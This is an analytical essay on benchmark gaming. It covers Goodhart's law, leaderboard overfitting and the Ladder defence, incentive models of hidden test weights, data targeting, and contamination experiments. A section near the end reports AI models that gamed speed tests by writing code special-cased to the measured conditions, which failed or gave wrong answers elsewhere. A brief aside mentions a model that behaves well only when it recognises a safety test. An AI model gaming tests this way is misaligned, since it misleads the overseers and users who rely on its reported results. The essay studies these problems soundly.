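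El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between score and goal occur (the tail of the distribution of gaps). Applied loosely to benchmarks, this means that a trick that adds two points can only reorder models that were nearly level, but one that adds thirty could put a poor model in first place. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes some practical evidence of harm from industry experience with search engines, where systems tuned to a single ranking metric may do worse on measures of user behaviour, such as how often people click on a result and how long they stay on the page.

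### Overfitting through repeated feedback

Noise becomes a more serious problem when developers can submit many times. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from data. Kaggle withholds the answers to its test questions, using some to calculate a public leaderboard during the competition and the rest for the final ranking. A team that tries hundreds of variants and keeps whichever scores best on the public leaderboard is partly selecting variants that happen to suit those questions. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

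Blum and Hardt describe an attack that raises a leaderboard score without any understanding of the subject. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, the attacker can submit hundreds of sheets of random answers, keep the ones that score at least 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote among the sheets kept. These sheets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their slight advantages into a larger one. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 answers. By a rough calculation, submitting 500 random sheets would produce a combined sheet that scores about 58% on those questions and close to 50% on the other 8,000. The advantage over chance grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions behind the leaderboard.

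The Ladder is a simple defence against this. The leaderboard shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best. Suppose the margin is one point and a team's best score is 71. If its next submission gets 71.6, the team still sees 71. If the submission gets 73.2, the team sees 73, because the Ladder also rounds. The team does not see small random differences, so it cannot exploit them. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is then at most proportional to about (log k / n)^(1/3), with k and n as before. If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the attacker's advantage under the ordinary system grows tenfold, but this limit grows by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates a suitable margin from the submissions. The protection weakens if one team secretly holds many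 accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Real competitors may overfit much less than this attack suggests. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that teams that use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than the previous one are effectively applying the Ladder themselves.

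Hardt has since made a broader argument of this kind in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put them on the internet, and for years this worked surprisingly well. When researchers tested image-recognition models on new data, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Hardt thinks language models have made rankings less reliable, because nobody controls their training data and a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. If equal preparation makes a comparison fair, a published profile that every developer exploited equally would inflate scores without necessarily changing the ranking. But developers are unlikely to exploit it equally, because they differ in budget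 and scruples.

The advantage a profile gives also differs from that of repeated feedback, which doesn't help Blum and Hardt's attacker on fresh questions. A developer who trains a model on recall because a profile shows that recall is important will also score higher on fresh questions with the same make-up. The Ladder would report this higher score accurately, even if the model were no better at interpreting contracts. Limited feedback and held-out test sets therefore offer little protection against the gaming that a profile might encourage.

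### Two abilities and two sets of weights

Economists usually analyse this kind of gaming with the multitask model, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1991. In the model, an employee divides effort among several duties, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Strong rewards for the duties that are easier to measure draw effort away from the rest.

A small version of the model fits the contract-law benchmark. A developer chooses how much effort to put into its model's deduction (e₁) and its recall of details (e₂). The benchmark mostly rewards recall, but lawyers mostly need deduction:

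score = 0.2e₁ + 0.8e₂

user value = 0.8e₁ + 0.2e₂

cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²)

The developer wants to maximise the score minus the cost. Extra effort on deduction raises the score at a rate of 0.2 and the cost at a rate of e₁, so the developer stops when e₁ reaches 0.2. Likewise, it stops at 0.8 for recall. In this model, the best effort on each ability equals the weight the developer expects it to have. If the developer knows nothing about the weights, it might assume they are equal and put 0.5 into each. The table compares four cases.

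| Actual weights (deduction, recall) | Weights the developer expects | Efforts | Score | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | The actual ones, because they are public | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | Equal, because they are secret | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | The actual ones, because they are public | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Equal, because they are secret | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

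Publishing the test's weights raises the score by 0.18 whether or not they match what users need. If the weights are wrong, publishing them also lowers user value by 0.18, which is benchmark gaming. If the test-maker has corrected them to match users' needs, user value rises by 0.18 instead. Keeping the corrected weights secret wastes the correction because the developer cannot respond to it.

Publication can help even if the test is imperfect. If users give deduction a weight of 0.8 and the developer would otherwise assume equal weights, publication benefits users whenever the test gives deduction more than half the weight. For example, if the test gives deduction a weight of 0.6, user value is 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.50 under secrecy.

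The result also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. Suppose it had trusted the benchmark's name and design document, and expected weights of 0.8 for deduction and 0.2 for recall. It would have chosen the efforts that were ideal for users and scored 0.32. A profile revealing the true weights would then lower user value from 0.68 to 0.32, twice the loss in the table. So a profile that contradicts a benchmark's label is the most useful kind for interpreting scores, but in this model it is also the most dangerous to publish if nobody corrects the test.

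Some of these differences arise because the developer works harder when the weights are public and unequal. The total cost of effort is 0.34 with either set of published weights, compared with 0.25 when efforts are equal. If the cost were held at 0.25 in every case, user value would be about 0.27 with the wrong weights published, 0.50 with secrecy and 0.58 with the corrected weights published. The order is the same, but the benefit of publishing the corrected weights is smaller.

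Unlike this imaginary developer, AI developers want satisfied customers as well as high scores. Adding that motive to the model raises user value in every case, but publishing the wrong weights still lowers it by 0.18. Interactions between abilities matter more, because the weights would make less difference if training for recall also improved deduction. The single large factor in benchmark scores is only weak evidence of such a benefit, since it may just reflect model size. The model also treats the published weights as exact. An actual profile is an estimate, and a developer who followed a bad one could end up with a lower score as well as a worse AI model.

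### When effort can be gaming or improvement

In the multitask example, all effort improves something. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add the option of cheating. In their example, a student's grade depends on a test and homework, and the student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. In one version, a unit of cheating adds 3 points to the test, a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework, and a unit of study adds 2 to each.

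Cheating is the quickest way to raise either mark, but study can still be the quickest way to raise the grade because it raises both marks. Suppose returns to effort are constant, a unit of study adds 2 points to each mark, and a unit of cheating adds 3 points to only one. If each mark counts for half the grade, study adds 2 points to the grade and cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, cheating on it adds 2.4 points and study still adds 2, so the student cheats. Study is the better choice as long as each mark counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If study adds only 1 point to each mark, and therefore 1 point to the grade, no choice of weights makes it the better choice, because one mark must count for at least half and cheating on that one adds at least 1.5 points.

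Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. Some mixtures of effort are impossible to encourage because the student can always earn more by switching to another mixture. Every other mixture can be encouraged with a weighted sum of the marks, and the teacher can announce the weights. A more complicated grading rule cannot encourage any additional mixtures, as long as higher marks never lower the grade.

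Openness about a benchmark is therefore safer when real ability raises many components at once and each shortcut raises only one. A profile could help test-makers find out whether one component has too much weight. But the proof assumes that the teacher knows how each kind of effort affects each mark, and benchmark makers rarely know how much a given amount of drilling or general training would add to each part of a score. Developers have a similar problem. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who may not fully understand either the rule or how their efforts affect what it measures. A profile gives developers information about the rule, but they still have to find out which training improves which ability.

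### When secrecy spreads effort

The best-known argument for hiding what a test covers comes from the economist Edward Lazear, who compares students with drivers in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). He shows that the best policy depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring. If there are few police, announcing where they are works better, because at least nobody will speed on those roads. If there are many police or the fines are high, keeping their locations secret works better, because drivers will then obey the limit everywhere.

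The same trade-off applies to exams. Suppose a course has ten topics, the exam covers one of them, and a student who has learned that topic gets a result worth 100. If the topic is secret, learning any one of the ten has an expected value of 10. A student who needs effort equivalent to 20 to learn each topic will learn nothing, but would learn the examined topic if the teacher announced it. If each topic takes effort equivalent to only 5, the student will learn all ten when the topic is secret and just the examined one when it is announced. An earlier version of the paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), concludes that tests should be clearly defined for younger children and vaguer for more advanced students.

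By this logic, secrecy works best for developers that can improve their models at low cost and gain a lot from a high rank, which probably describes the largest AI companies. A small laboratory that has the resources to improve only one ability might do more good if it knew which one the benchmark measured. Lazear's argument applies better to benchmarks with hidden items and a broad subject, because his exam covers an unknown sample of topics that are all worth learning. Many AI benchmarks have public items, so developers can already see roughly what they cover.

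Hidden weights are closer to what an ability profile would reveal. Truong and colleagues describe a model by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, in which an employer announces two possible sets of weights and then picks one at random. The worker does not know which set will apply, so has reason to put some effort into every task. Ederer, Holden and Meyer show that this can be better than any transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily.

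An invented example shows why a developer's attitude to risk matters. A developer has one unit of effort to divide between recall and deduction. A full unit produces 1.2 points of recall or 1 point of deduction. If the test-maker publishes equal weights, the developer puts all its effort into recall and scores 0.60. If the test-maker instead announces that a coin toss will decide which ability counts for 0.8 and which for 0.2, a developer who trains only recall will score either 0.96 or 0.24. Splitting the effort evenly gives 0.58 or 0.52. The average is lower, 0.55 instead of 0.60, but a cautious developer may accept that to avoid the risk of scoring 0.24. A developer who cares only about the average will still train only recall, despite the uncertainty.

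AI developers probably do know more than test-makers about what they can improve with little effort. It is less clear that they dislike this kind of risk. If most of the publicity goes to whoever comes first, a developer might prefer an even chance of scoring 0.96 to a safe score in the middle of the table. A company that reports results on many benchmarks also loses little by doing badly on one. Developers are more likely to be cautious about a safety test that they must pass before selling a model, because failing would block the sale and a very high score would bring little extra benefit.

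Truong and colleagues distinguish hidden rules from rules that nobody has settled yet. They cite work on contracts by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, which found that when some aspects of performance cannot be verified, it is often best to leave others unspecified too. For example, a government could tell developers that it will grade models on safety without committing in advance to the score needed for an A. Developers might try to guess a hidden threshold, but they cannot discover one that has not been set. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) warns that participants may regard rules chosen afterwards as unfair, and that whoever chooses them may abuse that power. He suggests postponing only part of the decision, such as the weights, and leaving that part to someone who is not directly involved.

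### Randomness that everyone knows about

A rule can also be unpredictable without being secret. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study people who can pay to look better than they are. One of their examples can be restated in terms of AI models and a safety certificate. Half of the models are safe. A certificate is worth 1 to a developer, and making an unsafe model look safe costs 0.5. If the certifier approves every model that looks safe, developers will make all the unsafe ones look safe and get them certified. The certifier could instead approve everything or reject everything, but would still be right only half the time.

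Now suppose the certifier announces that it will pass every model that looks safe and each of the others with a probability of 50%. Disguising an unsafe model raises its chance of a certificate from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.5, which is no more than the disguise costs, so developers have no reason to disguise their models. All the safe models pass, half of the unsafe ones fail, and the certifier is right 75% of the time.

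The rule in this example is completely public, including the odds. Truong and colleagues apply the result to AI by comparing it to a hidden, changing test set, on which the same model might score differently each time. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports making items unpredictable more than it supports hiding which abilities they require.

The result also depends on the certifier keeping its word. Once no developer disguises its model, the certifier can see which models are unsafe and would do better to reject all of those. If developers expect this, they will disguise their models. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. They suggest that it may be easier to commit to using noisier information, because an evaluator cannot act on details it never receives. A benchmark that draws a fresh sample of items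 for each test already has some of this noise, but a developer who can retake the test and report only its best result will benefit from the noise.

Two of Braverman and Garg's other assumptions fit AI poorly. They consider only one measured feature, whereas benchmarks draw on several abilities. They also assume that changing the feature never improves anyone's real quality. That is true of a model trained to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them, but not of one that became safer because its developer wanted the certificate. Discouraging developers from changing their models would prevent the real improvement as well as the gaming.

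### When secrecy backfires

Hiding a rule can make the evaluator's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that raises its standards because it knows loan applicants will try to improve their applications. Suppose applicants with a true score of at least 50 deserve a loan, and anyone can add up to 10 points through changes that don't affect whether they will repay. The bank sets the bar at 60. If applicants know this, everyone who deserves a loan can reach 60 and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 55, deserving applicants who start below 55 raise their scores only to 55, and those already above 55 do nothing. The bank then rejects every deserving applicant who started below 60.

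Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with a public rule

Some applicants would get a loan if the bank's rule were public but not if it were secret. If their share of the population is more than twice the public rule's error rate, secrecy is certain to make the bank's decisions less accurate. Even a small misunderstanding of the rule can affect many people, because applicants who know the rule tend to end up just above the bar, where a slight mistake decides the outcome. Secrecy can also make the decisions more accurate, since confused applicants sometimes behave in ways that cancel out the bank's own errors.

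They used data on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website, to estimate how much a bank's error rate rises when it keeps its lending rule secret. Each simulated applicant saw some earlier cases with the bank's decisions, worked out an approximate rule from them, and adjusted six details, such as available credit. Secrecy increased the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few cases, and by about 4 when they saw 4,096. When they saw only a few, roughly half of the deserving applicants lost loans they would have got under a public rule.

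These results assume that the bank has planned for gaming and expects applicants to respond to its actual rule. Few AI benchmarks are like this. The argument for openness is weaker when a test-maker takes scores at face value, because it has made no allowance for gaming that secrecy could upset. The argument becomes stronger as evaluators start to compensate for gaming. For example, an evaluator might expect developers to drill their models on recall and therefore demand very high recall scores. A developer who doesn't know this, and trains its model more evenly, could fail even though its model is good. Ghalme and colleagues also show that secrecy no longer poses a special problem if the bank can predict what applicants will believe, because it can then design its rule around those beliefs. An evaluator with a dozen well-known developers might manage this better than a bank with thousands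 of applicants.

None of these models quite describes an ability profile, which is an outsider's rough estimate of a rule that may already be partly visible. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) comes closer, since it deals with people who start with a guess about the rule and then receive partial information about it. But that information comes from the evaluator, who can choose what to reveal. Researchers who publish a profile don't control the benchmark, and the people who do may not react.

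### How long a rule can stay secret

Manheim expects the benefits of secrecy to wear off, because people can work out what an evaluator rewards by watching who gets rewarded. He thinks secret measures work best when evaluators use them once and then replace them, as schools do with exam papers. Even then, students who know what kinds of questions usually come up have an advantage. In credit scoring, people have organised to uncover a secret formula. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign in which members of the public donated their data to help reverse-engineer the formula behind SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring system.

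Each published leaderboard score reveals similar information. A developer with several models that differ in known ways can compare their scores to estimate what the test rewards, even if the test-maker has not disclosed any weights. If the items are public, the developer can profile the benchmark directly. Withholding a profile of a public benchmark therefore mostly keeps the information from people who lack the money or expertise to produce their own.

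Secrecy can therefore also be unfair. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that it favours insiders who know how a system works. Truong and colleagues cite research by Yahav Bechavod and others, which found that when groups share what they learn about a hidden rule, better-informed groups are more able to improve. In the loan simulations, too, poorly connected applicants were more likely to misjudge the rule. Among AI developers, the well-connected are companies that test many models and employ evaluation specialists. They would learn less from a published profile than a small laboratory or a customer choosing between models would.

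## Does knowing what a test rewards let a developer raise the score?

In the invented contract-law example, a developer raised its score by using a published profile to decide what to train. No published experiment follows the same steps. In the closest ones, developers had sample questions, whole test sets or the exact test conditions, and researchers measured how much scores rose and whether the gains carried over to other tasks. Any of these materials gives a developer more information than an ability profile does, so the results are closer to an upper limit on how much a profile could raise scores than to an estimate of the actual effect.

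### Choosing training text that resembles a benchmark

Developers first train language models on enormous collections of web pages, which they filter for quality. They often choose a filter by trying several and keeping the one whose models score best on standard benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) examines what happens when developers instead select text to match the benchmarks directly. The method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has three steps.

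First, the researchers use software to turn more than 14,000 benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Second, they rank the documents by similarity to each benchmark example and score each document by its best rank. A page on why ice floats could score highly because it closely matches one science question, even if it is unrelated to the other examples. Third, they train a small program on this sample to recognise high-scoring documents, use it to sort the full collection, and keep the top 10% of the text.

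The benchmark examples came from training sets, the practice questions that many benchmark makers release alongside the test. The researchers also removed copies of test items from one of the two web collections they used. BETR is therefore benchmark-specific training with little or no contamination, and a developer using an ability profile would be doing the same.

The researchers trained more than 500 models of different sizes. When they targeted ten standard benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge, common sense and language understanding, their models matched the scores of models trained with the best existing filters while using 35–55% of the computing power. They then tested the larger models on 39 other benchmarks. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion weights, all trained on the same amount of text from the same web collection.

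| How the researchers chose the text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| An existing filter, DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points, compared with the existing filter. Part of the gain reflects real improvement, since the model also answered new questions of the targeted kinds more accurately. But anyone who used the ten-benchmark average to measure general ability would rank the wrong model first. Targeting the 39 benchmarks caused no such drop, probably because they are so varied. In a separate test, performance on untargeted tasks stayed flat as the researchers went from one target benchmark to five, then rose steadily as they added more.

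Targeting a single benchmark produced much narrower models. The ten benchmarks include MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage. A model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag scored 61.5 on that benchmark but only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model trained on text chosen for MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag.

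Some benchmarks were also much easier to target than others. BETR matched the score of unfiltered text with about a tenth of the computing power on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but needed more than half on WinoGrande, the benchmark about pronouns. The researchers suggest that facts are concentrated in particular documents, while the skills behind language understanding are spread across ordinary text. If so, a profile showing that a benchmark depends on factual knowledge would help a developer more than one showing that it depends on understanding relationships.

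The method may also matter less for the largest models. Small models did best with the top 3% of the text and larger ones with the top 30%. The researchers fitted a formula to this trend:

percentage of text to keep = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is the number of calculations used in training. The formula reaches 100%, meaning no filtering at all, at about 4 × 10^25 calculations. That is far beyond the range they tested, and they warn that a different formula might fit better there. They also did not check whether the gains survive the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant.

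### Practice questions and leaked answers

Developers already use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, for example by adding instructions and answers in the same style, without including any test items. BETR is a systematic and more open version of this practice. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, credit its name, "training on the test task", to Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and others. Hardt's proposal to give every model the same extra training before comparing them is a remedy for it.

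*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison between this kind of practice and outright contamination. The team released several versions of its French and English language models. The Young version was trained mostly on text chosen for good writing. Pepper had further training with more questions and instructions, including the training sets of some benchmarks. Garlic was also trained on the test sets, including the answers.

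| Average benchmark score | Young | Pepper (practice questions) | Garlic (test items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 66.9 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| 24 billion weights | 64.3 | 65.9 | 81.1 |

Practice questions added less than two points, while the test items added three points to the smaller model and fifteen to the larger one. The larger model's MMLU score rose from 52.2 to 79.8 between the Pepper and Garlic versions. The small effect of practice seems to conflict with the BETR results, but BETR used practice questions to select all of the training text, whereas Godey and colleagues added them to the mixture late in training. They think a larger share of such material might have made more difference, but they lacked the computing power to check.

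Even training on the test items had less effect than one might expect. The 8-billion-weight model needed a final training mixture with 16% test data to match Qwen-2-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. At 75%, it still got some answers wrong, despite going through the test data hundreds of times in training. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mixture prevented complete memorisation. With even more test data, the model memorised the items so literally that its scores collapsed if the wording of the prompt differed slightly from the training version.

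The contamination made the 8-billion-weight model worse at some tasks. Another language model rated its continuations of short stories, and the ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point as the share of test data rose to 50%, while the grammar rating hardly changed. The 8-billion-weight model's score on the French version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 71.9 to 56.7, although its score on the English version improved.

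But the model did not get worse on benchmarks that were missing from the leaked material. Godey and colleagues tried four of these. Three scores changed by less than four points, while the score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4 to 56.3 in the version with 16% test data. The leaked tests included MMLU, which has questions on anatomy, so the model may have learned medical facts from them. It may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, evaluators cannot rely on a new benchmark in a related subject to expose a contaminated model, because the contamination may have raised that score too.

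Quality filters can make accidental contamination worse. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark items among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked them all with four quality filters. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline put every item from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make leaked items from those benchmarks about 20 times as common in the training data. DCLM's developers had trained this filter on question-and-answer material that they chose after repeated tests against benchmarks. The filter made for Gaperon, which selects for clear and accurate writing of any kind, did not noticeably favour the benchmark items. Selecting data for the qualities that benchmarks reward can therefore increase the share of leaked benchmark items.

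### A game between developers

Whether developers use such methods depends partly on what they expect their rivals to do. Godey and colleagues describe this as a game in which each developer chooses a contamination level c between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

where c̄ is the average level among its rivals. The number m measures how much a lead in contamination is worth in higher scores, and α measures the damage to the model's general ability. The chance of getting caught is p(c), which rises with c, and β is the penalty. The last term, γ, is a fixed cost that applies only if c is above 0.

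Suppose m is 10, α is 4, β is 10 and γ is 0.5, and the chance of getting caught is c². The developer then does best at c = 0.3. Compared with staying clean, it gains a net 1.8 from higher scores but loses 0.9 to the risk of detection and 0.5 to the fixed cost, which leaves it 0.4 ahead. Its rivals' choices do not affect this calculation, because it cannot change c̄. All the developers therefore choose 0.3, nobody gains a lead, and each ends up 2.6 worse off than if they had all stayed clean. If the penalty β doubles to 20, the best level of contamination falls to 0.15, where the benefit no longer covers the detection risk and the fixed cost together, so everyone stays clean.

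The developers of Gaperon decided not to remove benchmark items from their training data, because they would be comparing their models with others whose makers had not removed such items thoroughly or had not disclosed what they did.

The same game can describe training guided by an ability profile, although Godey and colleagues do not use it that way. Such training leaves no copied items for an auditor to find, so the risk of detection is close to zero. With the numbers above and no such risk, a developer would raise c to its maximum of 1. The main restraint would be α, the loss of general ability. The BETR experiment gives a rough idea of its size, with a loss of 2.1 points on the 39 untargeted benchmarks. That would deter a developer only if its customers noticed the loss or somebody published those scores.

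### How many tasks does it take to reach first place?

Developers care about rank as well as scores. Gordienko and colleagues calculate how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first. They treat the benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models. Training on a task then resembles shift bribery, a form of election fraud in which somebody pays voters to move one candidate up their ballots and leave the others in the same order.

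An invented election shows why the counting rule matters. Models A, B and C take five tests, and C's developer wants C to come first.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 75 | 82 | 70 | 77.0 |
| B | 76 | 74 | 79 | 78 | 72 | 75.8 |
| C | 74 | 72 | 73 | 76 | 40 | 67.0 |

Suppose training on a test raises C's score on it to 100. If the leaderboard ranks models by mean score, the developer needs to train only on test 5, which raises C's mean to 79 and puts it in first place.

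Now suppose the leaderboard gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each test. This is the Borda count, which produces the same ranking as average win rate when there are no ties. A starts with 8 points, B with 7 and C with none. Each test that C's developer trains on gives C two points and takes one from each rival. A still leads C by 7 to 2 after one test and by 6 to 4 after two. C takes the lead only after the third, by 6 to 5. C's very low score on test 5 no longer makes that test a better target than the others.

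With five tests, the developer can find the plan that takes the least effort by hand. Gordienko and colleagues prove that in general this problem is NP-hard for the Borda count and for average win rate, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This gives little protection in practice, because they found the exact answer for every model in two real benchmarks under four counting rules in no more than two hours on a laptop. There are also quick ways to find an approximate plan.

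The first benchmark was MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, each treated as a separate task. The second was BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks. The table gives the number of tasks the median model would need, first among all models and then among the quarter with the highest average scores.

| Ranking rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
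|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median score | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

Average win rate is the hardest to rig in every column, and mean score, the most common rule, is among the easiest. Strong models need the fewest tasks because they start close to the top, so the risk is greatest for the models people are most likely to choose. But a model's average win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Partly for this reason, the Stanford researchers who run HELM used mean scores instead for a new version in 2025.

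These numbers show what an attack would require if training worked perfectly. Gordienko and colleagues assume that a model gets full marks on every task it trains on, which the Gaperon results contradict. They also assume that its scores on all other tasks stay the same. This second assumption leaves out the main way an ability profile could help. If eight MMLU subjects all depended heavily on recalling details, a developer who improved that ability in a model might raise its scores on all eight without training it on any of them. The developer could then need fewer separate training efforts than the table suggests.

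Gordienko and colleagues warn about misuse much as Kim and colleagues do. They acknowledge that developers could use the analysis to learn how much training it takes to rig a leaderboard. To limit this, they publish results for whole groups of models and give no task-by-task instructions for any particular model.

### Programs that recognise the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows that something similar to deliberate benchmark gaming can happen without anyone intending it. Gallego asked three AI models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, to speed up graphics-chip programs for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, the model received the current program and its measured speed, then wrote a new version. Software tested the new version under a few fixed conditions, such as particular input sizes, and kept it if it was faster. After 10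 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program once under a condition that had not been used to select it.

The AI models sped up programs by at least 5% in 53 cases, but in 16 of these the gain did not carry over to the new condition. Two of the 16 had an innocent explanation, which was that the chip was already working at its limit there. Most of the others contained what Gallego calls fingerprints, meaning code that makes the program behave differently depending on the condition it runs under. Claude, for example, gave one program a fast path for problems of degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". The program became about eight times as fast as the original under the measured conditions, which all had degree 2, but 10% slower when the degree was 3. In another case, a program by Gemini ran 36 times as fast as the original in the tests but gave wrong answers under the new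 condition, because of an error in code that the tests never ran.

Three failures involved no recognition of this kind. In one, Gemini wrote a program for sorting data into groups. The program was nearly seven times as fast when the data were spread evenly, as they were in every test, but the advantage almost vanished when Gallego used data that fell mostly into a few groups. These failures are the closest parallel to a model trained for a benchmark's mix of abilities. Gallego found the weakness only because he changed the mix, since fresh data of the same kind would not have exposed it.

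Gallego also tested the effect of disclosure directly. He had accidentally described the held-out condition in the instructions for three of the tasks, and some of the winning programs contained a section written specifically for it. He reran those tasks with all three AI models, once with the original instructions and once with the revealing details removed. Four of the nine final programs had such a section when the details were included, and none of those four combinations of task and model produced one when the details were removed.

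Disclosure therefore changed the programs the AI models wrote, but it did not improve their overall results. Seven of the nine programs passed the final test when the condition was public, and eight passed when it was secret. Gallego points to one task where disclosure mattered. It involved Kyber, an encryption method whose arithmetic depends on a fixed number called the modulus, and the held-out condition used a different modulus. Under that condition, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.3 times the original's speed when the model was given the new modulus, and at 0.68 times when it was not.

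The other two AI models did the opposite on the same task, which weakens this evidence. Claude's program gave wrong answers and Gemini's was slower than the original program when the modulus was disclosed, but both were more than twice as fast as the original when it was hidden. Each model ran only once under each condition, so chance could explain much of any difference. Gallego repeated three of the other experiments, and the details varied a lot. One program had the same weakness as before but for a different reason, and in another case the speed-up seen the first time did not happen again.

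Secrecy also failed when the condition was easy to guess. In a task based on digital signatures, GPT-5.5 wrote a special case for the held-out size without being told it, because that size is part of a public standard. Gallego argues that a held-out condition is a useful check only if it comes from a range too large to cover with special cases. A program can include one for each of the few moduli in common use, but not for each of 100,000 possible input sizes. These results all come from one type of chip and one kind of programming. An AI model answering questions has less opportunity to detect and exploit such precise conditions than a program that can read them directly.

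### Test items, task format and the mix of abilities

A developer might know a benchmark's items, the form its tasks take, or the mix of abilities it requires. Knowing the items helps if the model trains on them, as the Garlic models did. But for choosing other training text, the items are barely more useful than practice questions. When the BETR researchers selected documents by their similarity to the test questions, the resulting model averaged 62.4 on the ten standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3 when they used practice questions. Keeping the test items secret would therefore not have prevented this kind of targeting.

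Knowing the form of the tasks has also raised scores, at least when developers had thousands of examples and used them to choose most of the training text. The gain depended heavily on how detailed their information was. In the BETR experiments at this smaller scale, training on unfiltered text gave an average score of 56.0. Comparing documents with each benchmark example separately raised it to 62.2. Averaging the examples within each benchmark gave 59.5, and averaging them all together gave 58.3, so these rougher descriptions kept about half and a third of the gain. An ability profile is also a rough description, but it consists of named abilities rather than averaged text, so these proportions may not apply to it.

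No published experiment appears to have tested whether knowing the mix of abilities helps. The nearest evidence is in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which also tested choosing text that resembled well-known sources instead of benchmarks. Text resembling Wikipedia gave a score of 55.9, no better than unfiltered text, even though the benchmarks include many general-knowledge questions. Text resembling code on GitHub gave 52.3, and text resembling mathematics exercises gave 60.4, although none of the ten benchmarks is mainly about mathematics. So even a developer who knows which abilities a benchmark rewards may not know what kind of text will improve them.

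A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Two teams would start with the same model, computing budget and benchmark, including its public practice questions, but only one team would get the ability profile. Researchers would then compare the two teams' models on the benchmark and on a wide range of other tasks. If the team with the profile did better only on the benchmark, the profile would have helped it game the test. If it also did better on the other tasks, the profile would have helped it build a better model.

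## Have real leaderboards been gamed with knowledge of what they reward?

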